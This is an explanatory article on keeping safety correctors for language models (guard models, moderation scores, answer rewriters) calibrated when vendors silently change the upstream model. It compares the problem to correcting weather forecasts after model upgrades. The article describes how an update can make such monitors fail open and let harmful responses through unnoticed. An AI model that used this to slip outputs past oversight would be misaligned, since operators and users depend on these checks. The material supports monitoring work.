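# Keeping a safety corrector calibrated when the vendor silently updates the model beneath it

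## What a safety corrector is and how a vendor's update can spoil it

A safety corrector is software that blocks, scores or rewrites a language model's output to make it safer. Organisations add one when they build a product on a model they do not own. A bank's customer-service assistant, for instance, may run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. The bank did not train that model and cannot inspect it, but it can decide what happens to each output. The organisation that runs the corrector and buys access to the model is called the operator. The vendor's model is called the upstream model because its output flows down into the corrector.

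Operators tune a corrector to the mistakes the upstream model makes at the time. Vendors keep changing their models, sometimes under the same name and without notice, and the corrector goes on applying settings that fit the old version. Weather services have dealt with a very similar problem for decades, because they correct a forecasting model's output with statistics that become outdated when a new model replaces it.

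### Where the corrector sits

An application reaches the upstream model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request contains the name of a model, the user's message and usually standing instructions from the operator. The vendor's servers run the model and return a response. The corrector acts after the operator's code receives the response and before any user sees it.

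OpenAI describes a simple version in its current developer guide. The application requests a response and moderation scores together, and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, such as harassment or instructions for self-harm. OpenAI tells developers to review the results before showing the text, and to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. If the application streams the response as the model writes it, the scores arrive only once the text is complete, so an operator that wants to block anything has to hold the text back until then.

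Other operators run a guard model, a language model trained further to classify text as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a model produces a score. The guard reads the user's prompt and the response, then computes a raw value z for each of two possible next words, "safe" and "unsafe". The score is e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe)), which lies between 0 and 1.

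A corrector can also rewrite answers. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model of the same name on questions, each with an original and a corrected answer. The model reads the user's question and the upstream model's answer, then writes a new answer. It doesn't need access to the upstream model's parameters, so an operator can apply it to answers from a vendor's API.

### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

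The operator chooses a threshold, and the corrector acts on any item that scores at or above it. Any threshold produces two kinds of error, measured by the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items the corrector acts on, and the miss rate, which is the share of harmful items it lets through. Together, these two rates make up the operating point. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives.

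Most of the arithmetic from here on uses the same example. An operator receives 100,000 responses a day from the upstream model, of which 0.2%, or 200, are harmful and 99,800 are harmless. The operator's threshold flags 1% of the harmless responses, or 998 a day, and catches 80% of the harmful ones, or 160, which leaves 40 harmful responses that get through. Although the corrector is fairly good, only about one in seven of the 1,158 responses it flags is harmful, because harmful responses are so rare that the 1% of harmless responses flagged by mistake outnumber them.

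Researchers often summarise a corrector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on any threshold, so it is a poor guide to whether a deployed corrector still works. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that an update which shifts every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged but can still move harmless items across the threshold.

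In the running example, suppose that the raw scores of harmless and harmful responses follow two bell curves of the same width, far enough apart to give the 1% false positive rate and 80% catch rate above. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the corrector flags roughly 3,400 harmless responses a day instead of 998, and catches 182 harmful ones instead of 160. If the update lowers every score by the same amount, false positives drop to about 235 a day, but the number of harmful responses that get through rises from 40 to 73. AUROC is about 0.987 before the update and after either shift.

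Shire and Kim say that a corrector "fails closed" when its false-positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" when that rate falls to half or less. Both shifts in the example qualify. In one of their measurements, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC barely changed. But they worked with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states as it processes a prompt, and an operator using a vendor's API can't access those states.

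### Two meanings of "calibrated"

People who work on correctors use the word "calibrated" for two different properties.

One is probability calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Liu and colleagues computed it for nine guard models on twelve datasets and found none that was well calibrated. The lowest average error on responses was 11.4%, and several of the guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

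The other property is a stable operating point. The operator set the threshold so that the corrector flags 1% of harmless responses and catches 80% of harmful ones, and the corrector is calibrated as long as those rates hold. Shire and Kim explicitly use the word in this sense.

A corrector can give accurate probabilities without keeping a steady false-positive rate, and vice versa. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) notes that a guard model can rank unsafe examples well around its threshold and still assign unreliable probabilities. Such a guard may give 0.97 to items that are harmful half the time, yet an operator who sets the threshold at 0.97 can get a steady 1% false-positive rate as long as the upstream model stays the same. Conversely, the probabilities may stay accurate after an update, but the new version may write many more borderline responses, correctly scored at 0.5. With a threshold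 of 0.4, more harmless responses are then flagged, so the false-positive rate rises even though the scores are still correct.

OpenAI's documents use both senses. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) advertises "calibrated scores", meaning scores that better represent the probability of a violation. The developer guide uses the other sense, adjusting the operator's cut-offs, when it warns that policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time" because OpenAI keeps upgrading the moderation model itself. An operator that rents both the upstream model and the scorer therefore has to watch both for changes.

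Keeping a corrector calibrated through a vendor's update mainly means maintaining its operating point, because the operating point determines how many users have an answer wrongly blocked and how many receive a harmful one. From here on, "calibrated" on its own refers to the operating point, and "probability calibration" is written in full.

### Over-blocking and missing

An update can spoil the operating point even when it improves the upstream model. Suppose the new version is more cautious and adds a safety warning to 3,000 harmless responses a day that previously had none. The warnings mention overdoses, weapons or self-harm, which the corrector learned to associate with unsafe responses. OpenAI's guide notes that a refusal can still trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. If the corrector flags a third of the 3,000, false positives nearly double, from 998 to about 1,970 a day.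 A change of style alone, such as longer answers or differently formatted lists, could have a similar effect if the corrector learned to rely on style in training.

A safer model also makes each flag less likely to be correct. If the number of harmful responses falls from 200 to 50 a day and both error rates stay the same, the corrector catches 40 of them and still flags about 1,000 harmless ones. One flag in 26 is then correct, down from one in seven. The operator may reasonably decide that the old threshold is now too strict, even though the corrector is still as well calibrated as before by the definitions above.

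The other kind of problem arises when the new version fails in ways that are new to the corrector. Suppose it produces 100 additional harmful responses a day, of a new type, and the corrector catches 20 of them. The number that get through triples, from 40 to 120, but the total number of flags rises only from 1,158 to about 1,180, too small a change to notice on a chart. Users tend to complain when harmless requests are blocked, so over-blocking gets noticed, but misses rarely do unless someone reads and labels responses that the corrector passed.

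The miss rate can also mislead by itself. Suppose the vendor adds its own filter, which removes 120 of the most blatant harmful responses a day, all of which the corrector would have caught. The corrector catches 40 of the remaining 80. Its miss rate has risen from 20% to 50%, but the same 40 harmful responses still reach users. An operator needs the counts as well as the rates to distinguish this from a real deterioration.

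Some evidence suggests that a guard model's performance depends on which model wrote the text it checks. Liu and colleagues ran the same guards on ten models' responses to jailbreak attacks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Llama-Guard3's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught, ranged from 60.0 on responses from Llama 2 to 91.2 on responses from Starling. F1 also changes with the proportion of harmful items in each set, so differences in how well the guard works probably don't explain the whole range. The study also compared ten separate models, and two successive versions of one model may well differ less.

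### What can change behind an unchanged name

The name in the operator's request may be a snapshot, a dated identifier meant to denote one fixed version, or an alias, which the vendor may point to a different version over time. Neither name covers everything that shapes a response. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, define a silent update as a change to the deployed system without disclosure that ties it to a specific named version and effective date. On their definition an undisclosed change to a vendor's safety classifier counts, even if the model underneath stays the same. The layers that matter most to a corrector are these:

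- The weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records that on 17 October the name deepseek-flash began to deliver a new version with shorter output. DeepSeek announced the change, so it was not silent. A corrector tuned on the longer responses faces the same shift whether or not anyone at the operator read the announcement.
- Compression. Vendors often store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and money, a step called quantization, and this can alter behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Together AI publishes the precision at which it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq, another host, serves the same weights at a precision it does not disclose.
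- The system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor can place ahead of the user's message. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction to write more briefly, which the company added to its coding product on 16 April 2026 and withdrew four days later because it hurt the quality of the code. Anthropic's API was unaffected, so this particular change did not reach operators who call the models directly.
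- Vendor-side filters. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, according to Abraham and Bucknall. A corrector tuned behind one of the two services may therefore see a different mix of responses behind the other.
- Routing, the rules that decide which model or machine handles a request. When DeepSeek retired its V4 Flash model in September 2026, it temporarily routed requests for the old name to the successor, V4.1 Flash.
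- The serving software that runs the model. InfoQ (2025) reported that three separate bugs, in infrastructure, routing logic and compilation, degraded Claude's responses in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident notice, lists the problem as resolved on 17 September. A bug of this kind changes behaviour without anyone at the vendor having decided on an update.

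Outsiders can sometimes detect that something has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports changes on xAI's grok-4 and Azure's GPT-4o, among others, during the second half of 2025. Identifying which layer changed is much harder. Abraham and Bucknall say that, for closed models, they cannot directly tell a change in the model from a change in its deployment. This distinction matters less than it might seem, because the corrector receives only the resulting text.

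### The parallel with weather forecasting

Weather models make systematic errors, such as forecasting temperatures that are too low in a particular valley. Weather services reduce these errors by post-processing, which applies a statistical correction learned from past forecasts and observations. The classic method, model output statistics, uses regression to predict the observed weather from the model's output. Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, explain that these methods usually assume the model's errors keep the same character over time, and that upgrades to the model can break this assumption. The operator of a safety corrector relies on the same assumption about the upstream model.

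| Weather forecasting | Language-model safety |
|---|---|
| Forecast from the weather model | Response from the upstream model |
| Observation of the actual weather | Safety label, harmful or harmless |
| Post-processing | Safety corrector |
| Reforecast: a forecast for a past date, made with the current weather model | Replay: stored prompts sent to the new version to collect its responses |

No published study appears to have tested the weather services' methods on a language-model corrector. The reason to borrow them is that the two problems have a similar structure, though they match least well in the second row of the table. A thermometer gives the true temperature the next day at almost no cost, but a safety label requires a person or another model to judge a response against a policy. In the running example, a random sample of 1,000 responses would also contain only two harmful ones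 on average.

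## How weather forecasts are corrected, and why a new forecast model spoils the correction

A weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, solves the equations of physics for each one, and produces a single temperature for the whole box. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting, 2013) uses forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, in which the boxes are about 32 km across, wide enough to hold both a valley and the mountains around it. Air cools by roughly 6.5°C for each kilometre of height. If the ground in the model's box is 300 metres higher than a weather station on the valley floor, the model's temperature for that station will be about 2°C too low on average, even if the model simulates the atmosphere very well overall.

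In *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts*, Kalnay gives this mismatch between real and modelled terrain as one reason not to use a model's output directly as a forecast for a town. Models also represent local influences on the weather poorly, and some do not predict things people want to know, such as visibility. Vannitsem and colleagues also cite processes too small for the grid, which the model can only approximate, and errors in each forecast's starting description of the atmosphere.

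Part of the resulting error is random and changes from day to day. The rest is systematic, meaning it recurs with the same sign and a similar size in similar conditions. Meteorologists call the average error the bias. Statistical correction can remove systematic errors because they show up in past forecasts, but it can't fix a forecast that has a storm in the wrong place.

### Model output statistics

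Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry of the US National Weather Service defined model output statistics (MOS) in 1972. The method takes several years of a model's past forecasts, pairs each with what the station later observed, and finds the equation that best predicts the observation from the model's output:

ô = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_J x_J

- ô is the corrected forecast for the station, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature.
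- x₁ to x_J are the predictors. There are J of them, mostly values from the model's output, such as its humidity or its temperature 1,500 metres up. They can also include the time of year, the station's latitude or a recent observation.
- c₁ to c_J are the coefficients. Each is the amount by which the corrected forecast changes when its predictor rises by one unit and the others stay the same.
- c₀ is a constant, which shifts every forecast by the same amount.

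The archive holds N past forecasts, where o_n is the observation on occasion n and ô_n is the value the equation gives. Least-squares regression chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors, (o₁ − ô₁)² + … + (o_N − ô_N)². At the minimum, the derivative of this sum with respect to each coefficient is zero. The condition for c₀ makes the errors add up to exactly zero, so the corrected forecast has no bias over the archive. The conditions for the other coefficients ensure that the remaining errors have no linear relationship with any predictor. For example, if the model's cold error is largest on days when it predicts clear skies, and cloud cover is one of the predictors, the equation removes that pattern too. In the simplest case, where the only predictor is the model's own temperature and that temperature is always 2 degrees too low, the regression gives c₁ = 1 and c₀ =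 2.

In Kalnay's comparison of one-day temperature forecasts at eight US stations in July and August 1997, the raw model had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 5.36 degrees, and MOS, which used more than ten predictors, reduced it to 2.29 degrees. A regression on the model's own temperature alone reduced it to 2.67 degrees. That last figure is too optimistic because the regression was tested on the same two months it was trained on, but it suggests that simple systematic errors made up much of the raw model's error.

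MOS can also forecast whether an event will happen. UCAR's *Intelligent Use of Model-Derived Products*, a training course for forecasters, gives the example of more than 0.1 inches of rain in three hours. The developer codes each past occasion as 1 if that much rain fell and 0 if it did not. The regression then produces a number that forecasters can read as a probability, which is the closest weather equivalent of a guard model's score.

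Kalnay writes that the method works best when the training period covers at least several years, the model stays the same throughout, and the service then applies the equations to that same model. These conditions favour "frozen" models, but developers want to keep improving their models. UCAR notes that significant upgrades can come as often as every six months.

Glahn faced this conflict before MOS had a name. In *Operational NWP Postprocessing* (2020), he recalls that in the mid-1960s he wanted to relate local weather to the output of the main US forecasting model. He needed a long record from one version, but the models were changing too quickly. He and Lowry adapted two simpler models into a small one for the eastern United States, ran it themselves and built a record of its forecasts. Their first product, a surface wind forecast, went out to forecasters in June 1968. They had only a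 few months of data, so they fitted the equations to data pooled from all the stations.

### Perfect prog

An older method does not need a frozen model. William Klein of the US Weather Bureau championed it from the 1940s, and it became known as perfect prog, short for "perfect prognosis". It uses observations of large-scale and local weather at about the same time to fit an equation linking the two. In one example from UCAR's course, the equation relates rain or snow at a station to the thickness of the layer of air between two pressure levels, which is smaller when the air is colder. To make a forecast, the service puts the model's predicted thickness into the equation instead of an observed one. The method is named for this step, in which the service in effect treats the model's output as perfect (Glossary of Meteorology, *Perfect prognostic*).

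The training data contain no model output, so the equation stays valid when the model changes. For the same reason, the equation can't remove the model's bias. If the local temperature rises by k degrees for every degree that the temperature rises at the height used for prediction, a model that is 2 degrees too cold at that height makes the local forecast 2k degrees too cold.

Klein saw how much his equations depended on the quality of their input. In a 1948 study of winter rainfall in the Tennessee Valley, they gave the right rainfall class about two-thirds of the time when he used observed maps of the upper air. When he used maps that forecasters had predicted, they were right only about a quarter of the time, less often than an official forecaster working without them. Forecasts of the upper air were poor at the time, so random error probably accounts for much of that drop.

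Perfect prog also produces misleading probabilities for distant days. A five-day forecast is less reliable than a one-day forecast, so its rain probabilities should stay closer to the long-term average. Glahn (2013) recalls in *Statistics in Hydrometeorological Forecasting* that perfect-prog probabilities varied about as much at long range as at short range. MOS equations avoid this because their training data include the model's poor long-range forecasts, and the regression gives those less weight.

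According to UCAR, perfect-prog forecasts are therefore likely to improve when the model does, whereas reducing the model's systematic errors makes MOS forecasts worse until the service updates the training data.

### What an old correction does to a new model

It may seem odd that a better model can lead to worse forecasts, but simple arithmetic shows why. Let b_old be the old model's bias at a station, meaning its average forecast minus the average observation. In the simplest form of MOS, the correction subtracts b_old from every forecast. If the service installs a new model with bias b_new and leaves the correction in place, the corrected forecast has a bias of

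b_new − b_old

This is zero only if the bias has not changed. The old correction does more harm than good when it leaves a larger bias than the new model had by itself, which is when |b_new − b_old| > |b_new|. Squaring both sides and cancelling b_new² gives b_old² > 2·b_new·b_old. Dividing by 2·b_old² then gives

b_new / b_old < 1/2

So the old correction becomes harmful once the bias falls below half its former size or changes sign. The table shows this for a model that used to be 2 degrees too cold (b_old = −2).

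| Bias of the new model | Bias after the old correction | Effect of the old correction |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | Helps, but no longer enough |
| −2 | 0 | Works as intended |
| −1.5 | +0.5 | Still helps |
| −1 | +1 | Swaps a cold bias for an equal warm one |
| 0 | +2 | Spoils an unbiased forecast |
| +1 | +3 | Triples the bias |

If the old model was 2 degrees too cold and the new one is only 1 degree too cold, the old 2-degree correction makes forecasts 1 degree too warm, so it no longer helps. If the new model has no bias, the correction gives the forecasts a warm bias of 2 degrees. On a night when the temperature will fall to −1°C, the new model may correctly predict −1°C, but the public gets a forecast of +1°C and no frost warning.

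The break-even at half is measured against the new model's raw output, but people who rely on the corrected forecast will compare it with what they had before the upgrade. By that standard, any change in bias makes the forecast worse unless something else improves. Suppose the random part of the error has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Before the upgrade, the corrected forecast has no bias, so its typical error is also 2 degrees. If the upgrade removes the model's bias entirely, the old correction introduces a 2-degree bias, and the corrected forecast's typical error rises to √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 degrees.

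Upgrades usually reduce random error as well, which can hide the damage. If the new model is 1 degree too cold and its random error has fallen to 1.5 degrees, the corrected forecasts are 1 degree too warm on average, and their typical error is √(1.5² + 1²), or 1.8 degrees. That is better than the old 2 degrees, so a chart of overall accuracy would show an improvement, even though refitting the correction would bring the typical error down to 1.5.

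After a model upgrade in Canada in September 2001, a correction that still relied largely on the old version's forecasts turned a cold bias into a slight warm one. Vannitsem and colleagues report that corrections often get worse for a while after a model change, even when the service keeps adding recent forecasts to the training data, and that the effect varies widely with the type of weather.

A correction that stays in use for years may outlast several models. Primo, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts*, list the main changes to the German weather service's high-resolution forecasting system. In 2017 the system began taking its starting conditions and the weather at its borders from new sources, in May 2018 it got a finer grid and a larger area, and in February 2021 a different model replaced it. *Sequential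 model confidence sets* (2024) examines wind-gust corrections for the same system. These corrections were trained on data that ended in 2015, before all of these changes, and the paper warns that such corrections may not help later versions as much.

A model upgrade can also make a threshold wrong. In another of UCAR's examples, forecasters expect cloud wherever the model's relative humidity reaches 70%. If the model is too dry, they need a lower cut-off, perhaps 60 or 65%. If an upgrade then fixes the dryness but the forecasters keep the lower cut-off, they will predict cloud too often. A safety corrector's threshold becomes too low in much the same way when an update raises the scores of harmless responses.

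Among safety correctors, the closest match to the temperature example is one that rewrites answers. Suppose an operator trained a rewriter to add caution to the answers of a rather reckless model. If the next version is already cautious enough, the rewriter may make its answers worse by adding warnings they don't need. The break-even at half has no exact equivalent here, because caution isn't measured on a scale like temperature.

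### When the new model varies more or less than the old one

So far the correction has only added or subtracted a constant. Some models also vary too little, so that their warm days are not warm enough and their cold nights not cold enough. Correcting this takes a slope as well as a constant. Demaeyer and Vannitsem (2020), in *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing*, use a form of MOS with a single predictor, the model's own forecast f:

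corrected forecast = α + βf

β = σ_o / σ_f

α = (average observation) − β × (average forecast)

Here σ_o is the standard deviation of the observations and σ_f that of the model's forecasts. The slope β scales the forecasts so that they vary as much as the observations do, and the intercept α is the difference that then remains between the two averages. Ordinary least squares would also multiply the slope by the correlation between forecasts and observations, which pulls uncertain forecasts towards the average. This version omits the correlation because it allows for errors in the observations as well as in the model.

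For example, suppose winter temperatures at a station average 5°C with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the old model's forecasts average 3°C with a standard deviation of 4. Then β = 5/4 = 1.25, and α = 5 − 1.25 × 3 = 1.25. Now suppose a new model predicts every temperature at the station perfectly. It needs no correction, so the right values would be β = 1 and α = 0. With the old values, the corrected forecasts average 1.25 + 1.25 × 5 = 7.5°C, which is 2.5 degrees too warm, and their standard deviation is 6.25 instead of 5.

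The average error is now larger than the 2 degrees of bias that the upgrade removed, because the old slope magnifies the change. In general, the corrected forecast has a bias of β(b_new − b_old), and it is as biased as the raw forecast once the raw bias has shrunk to β/(1 + β) of its former size. That fraction is half for β = 1, as before, but about 56% for β = 1.25, so the old correction becomes harmful a little sooner.

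The error also depends on the true temperature. At 15°C, the corrected forecast is 20°C. At −5°C, the corrected forecast is right, because the errors in the slope and the intercept happen to cancel. A forecaster who checked the correction only on very cold nights would find nothing wrong with it. An operator who tests a safety corrector on only one narrow kind of prompt runs a similar risk.

Warnings triggered at a fixed temperature become too rare for cold and too frequent for heat. If the station's temperatures follow a bell curve, about 16% of them are below freezing, but only 11.5% of the corrected forecasts are, so the service misses more than a quarter of the frosts. Only 2.3% of the true temperatures are above 15°C, compared with 11.5% of the corrected forecasts.

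Demaeyer and Vannitsem calculate how much the right coefficients change when a model changes, to avoid rerunning old forecasts. Their method assumes that the change to the model is fairly small. The new slope equals the old slope multiplied by the old model's standard deviation and divided by the new model's, which in the example gives 1.25 × 4/5 = 1. They derive this for two simple random processes, one representing reality and the other the model, and then turn to a simplified model of the atmosphere in which they alter the friction and the temperature gradient.

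### Why the stated uncertainty can go wrong too

Weather services also estimate how uncertain their forecasts are. They run the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and sometimes with slightly different physics, to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. The more these forecasts differ, the less predictable the weather should be.

Raw ensembles are often too narrow, and the observed weather falls outside their range more often than it should. Corrections therefore adjust the spread along with the average. In the example for temperature that Schefzik and colleagues describe, the corrected forecast is a bell curve with

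mean = a + b₁x₁ + … + b_M x_M

variance = c + dS²

where x₁ to x_M are the forecasts of the M ensemble members, and S² is the ensemble variance, the average squared distance of the members from their own mean. The coefficients a and b₁ to b_M correct the average in the same way as MOS. The other two correct the uncertainty: c sets a minimum variance, and d controls how strongly the stated uncertainty responds to the ensemble's spread. The service estimates all of them from past forecasts, so a new model can make any of them outdated.

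Suppose the old ensemble typically had a standard deviation of 1 degree, while the errors of its average had a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Setting c = 0 and d = 4 doubles the stated standard deviation and makes it correct. A new model then replaces the old one. Its average is exactly as accurate as before, but its ensemble already has the correct standard deviation of 2 degrees. The old correction doubles this to 4 degrees. If the average forecast for a night is 3°C, the stated chance of frost is 23%, although the true chance is 7%. A check of the bias alone would miss the problem, because the average is still sound.

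The opposite error is more dangerous. If the new ensemble's standard deviation is only half a degree but its average is no more accurate than before, the old correction gives a stated standard deviation of 1 degree. A range that should contain the observed temperature 90% of the time then contains it only 59% of the time. On the same 3°C night, the stated chance of frost is about 0.1%, but the actual chance is about 7%.

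## How weather services keep their corrections current

The easiest response to a new weather model is to leave the old correction alone. For wind gusts in Germany, this worked better than bias calculations might suggest. *Sequential model confidence sets* tracks eight corrections, none fitted to data later than 2015, through the three main changes to the forecasting system and on to June 2023. At each date it lists the methods that could still be the best, based on their average error since 2016. With errors averaged over 166 stations, the raw forecasts dropped off this list first and never returned, while two corrections that use neural networks stayed on it throughout.

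The average runs from 2016, so good results under the earlier versions can mask a later decline. At 55 of the stations, some corrections that had dropped off the list came back towards the end, mostly after the February 2021 model change. This suggests that the change hurt some corrections more than others. The study never refitted any of the eight corrections, so it can't show how much refitting would have helped.

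A service needs data on the new model's errors to refit a correction, but it usually has very little on the day of the switch.

### Blending old and new data

The Meteorological Service of Canada used an updateable version of MOS, called UMOS, that let data from a new model take over gradually. It first ran operationally in September 2000, according to Vallée and Wilson's *Updateable Model Output Statistics*. UMOS refitted its equations about once a week, which took little computation because least-squares regression needs only certain totals, not the individual past forecasts.

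Suppose the only predictor is the model's own temperature, x, and the station later observes a temperature o. The service keeps five running totals: the number of cases n, and the sums Σx, Σo, Σx² and Σxo over all cases. The coefficients are

c₁ = (n·Σxo − Σx·Σo) / (n·Σx² − (Σx)²)

c₀ = (Σo − c₁·Σx) / n

If the model forecasts 1, 3 and 5°C on three days and the station records 3, 5 and 7°C, then n = 3, Σx = 9, Σo = 15, Σx² = 35 and Σxo = 53. These totals give c₁ = 24/24 = 1 and c₀ = 6/3 = 2, so the correction adds 2 degrees. Each new day adds one term to every total, so the service never has to revisit earlier days.

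With more predictors, the totals form a table of sums of squares and cross-products. *Post-Processing at the Meteorological Service of Canada* (Gagnon and Casati, 2016) reports 18 candidate predictors for temperature. With the observation and the constant, these produce 210 different totals, whether the data cover 35 days or 3,500. The service kept a separate table for each station, season, daily run, lead time and type of forecast. When the weather model changed, it started a new set of tables.

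To fit the next equations, the service multiplied every total in the old table by one weight and every total in the new table by another, then added the two tables together. It chose the weights by a few rules:

- It used no data from the new model until it had at least 30 cases, or 35 for the chance of rain.
- It considered 300 cases the minimum for stable equations, so it weighted the old cases to bring the effective sample up to 300.
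- A new case counted for more than an old one, with a maximum weight of 1.6 in the rain equations.
- The old data dropped out once the new model had supplied 300 cases for temperature, 325 for wind or 350 for rain.

Suppose a rain equation has 35 new cases and 700 old ones. At the maximum weight of 1.6, the new cases count as 56. The old cases make up the other 244 of an effective sample of 300, so each has a weight of about 0.35. A new case then counts about 4.6 times as much as an old one, and the new model supplies 19% of the effective sample, compared with 5% if every case counted equally. The weight of 1.6 has to fall as new cases accumulate, because at that weight 188 of them would fill the whole sample, and the service kept some old data until it had 350 new cases.

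Blending reduces the harm from an outdated correction in proportion to the share of new data. If the new model supplies a share s of the effective sample and the correction only subtracts an average bias, the corrected forecast has a remaining bias of

(1 − s)(b_new − b_old)

Blending keeps the equations stable but removes the old bias slowly. In the earlier example, the old model was 2 degrees too cold and its replacement has no bias. If temperature cases get the same weights, a 19% share for the new cases still leaves the forecasts 1.6 degrees too warm. After 100 new cases, which take more than three months to collect, their share is at most 53% and the forecasts are still at least 0.9 degrees too warm.

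The service first used the system during a model change on 11 September 2001, when it replaced the part of the model that simulates the land surface. It had run the new model alongside the old one for six weeks beforehand, which supplied about 35 cases, so the equations used on the first day were already based partly on data from the new model.

Over the following three weeks, at about 220 stations, the raw model was too cold, especially in the afternoon. Perfect-prog forecasts had a similar cold bias. The blended equations overcorrected, leaving the slight warm bias mentioned earlier, which was smaller than either cold bias. They also explained 2 to 3% more of the variance in observed temperature than perfect prog did. That figure excludes each station's average bias, so it measures how well the forecasts tracked day-to-day changes.

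For wind speed, the blended equations predicted the right category 53% of the time, compared with 36% for perfect prog and 39% for the raw model. For rain, they had a slight advantage during the first 18 hours and almost none after that. The blended equations also predicted the lightest wind category too often, which made the program that writes the public forecasts mention wind too much. Anything tuned to the output of a correction may need adjusting when the correction changes.

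The September test did not compare the blended equations with equations fitted only to the old model. Vallée and Wilson made that comparison the next winter, from January to early April 2002. By then the blended equations drew on two to five months of winter data from the new model. The old equations overcorrected the cold bias more than the blended ones did. For cloud amount, sorted into four categories, the blended equations predicted the right category more often at all 16 lead times, but by only 1.3 percentage points on average. The gap was largest at nine hours, where the blended equations were right 43.8% of the time and the old ones 41.0%.

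UMOS needed a lot of upkeep. Gagnon and Casati mention its many equations and the constant monitoring they required, for instance when a station changed. Perfect prog needed almost no maintenance, but Gagnon and Casati wonder whether it had received too little, since one set of equations dated from 1987 and its developer had retired. In 2016, they still listed resistance to frequent model updates among the things Canada's corrections needed.

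One difficulty is that collecting 300 cases took about two years. The Meteorological Service of Canada's *Chronology of changes to the Global Deterministic Prediction System (GDPS)* lists the five main versions of its global model between December 2015 and June 2024, spaced 20 to 30 months apart. If each version had started a new set of tables, the equations would have contained some data from earlier versions for most of that time. The log also records the date and hour of much smaller changes, such as adding data from a single satellite.

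On 23 July 2025 the service introduced PROGNOS, a "modernized version of UMOS", for the global model. Sandrine Edouard, who coordinates access to the service's open data, told users that PROGNOS would replace UMOS in October and that UMOS forecasts would stay available until then so they had time to switch. Environment and Climate Change Canada, the service's parent department, said UMOS had been in use for 25 years. The department's *Global Deterministic Prediction System (GDPS) statistically post-processed by PROGNOS-MLR* lists multiple linear regression as the new system's method, so the basic form of the equations has not changed.

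### Reforecasts

A service that can run the new model on past dates can update its correction without waiting for new data. It runs the model from the archived starting conditions for a day several years ago and pairs the resulting forecast with what the station observed. After repeating this for enough dates, it fits the correction as if the new model had been in use all along. Vannitsem and colleagues describe this as the ideal solution.

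The old observations remain valid because the weather on a past date didn't depend on which model forecast it. In replay for a language model, however, the new version writes new responses, and the old safety labels may not fit them.

Reforecasts take a lot of computing. Canada's ensemble system produces a 32-day forecast once a week. According to Gagnon and Casati, the service also ran reforecasts for the matching date in each of the previous 20 years, with four ensemble members per year, or 80 extra runs a week. It pooled the 400 runs from the five weeks around the forecast date to calculate the model's own average, spread and percentiles for that time of year. It could then judge whether a forecast was warm or cold compared with the model's usual forecasts.

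Demaeyer and Vannitsem report that the European Centre and the US National Weather Service each produce hundreds of reforecasts a week, and that storing and managing the results is a large task. The same computing power could instead run the live model on a finer grid, so a service has to weigh a better correction against a better model.

Rare events are the strongest reason to spend computing time on reforecasts. Suppose a dangerous wind gust occurs at a station on 1% of days. A 30-day record has a 74% chance of containing none, and a 300-day record contains three on average. Daily reforecasts over 20 years would include about 73. A year of weekly reforecasts, each covering one date in each of 20 past years, would include about ten. Extra ensemble members don't add to these totals, because they are more forecasts of the same events.

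Reforecasts also help with forecasts several weeks ahead. Little of the weather is predictable at that range, so a correction needs many cases to separate the predictable part from chance.

### Sliding windows

Many services train their corrections on recent forecasts. Each day the service drops the oldest case, adds the newest and refits the correction. It doesn't need to know that the model has changed, because the daily updates eventually remove all forecasts from the old version.

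A longer window reduces the random error in the correction but makes it slower to adjust after an upgrade. If the random error of a single forecast has a standard deviation of σ degrees, and errors on different days are independent, the average bias over N days has a standard error of σ/√N. If an upgrade changes the bias by D degrees, the correction has yet to absorb D(1 − k/N) degrees of that change after k days. The table uses σ = 2 and D = 2.

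| Length of window | Standard error of the estimated bias | Bias left 15 days after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.37 degrees | 1.0 degrees |
| 90 days | 0.21 degrees | 1.7 degrees |
| 365 days | 0.10 degrees | 1.9 degrees |

If upgrades come every T days, the average squared error of the correction is roughly

σ²/N + D²N/(3T)

The first term is the random error, which falls as the window gets longer. The second is the harm done by old forecasts, averaged over the whole period between upgrades, and it grows with the window. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best length:

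N = (σ/D)·√(3T)

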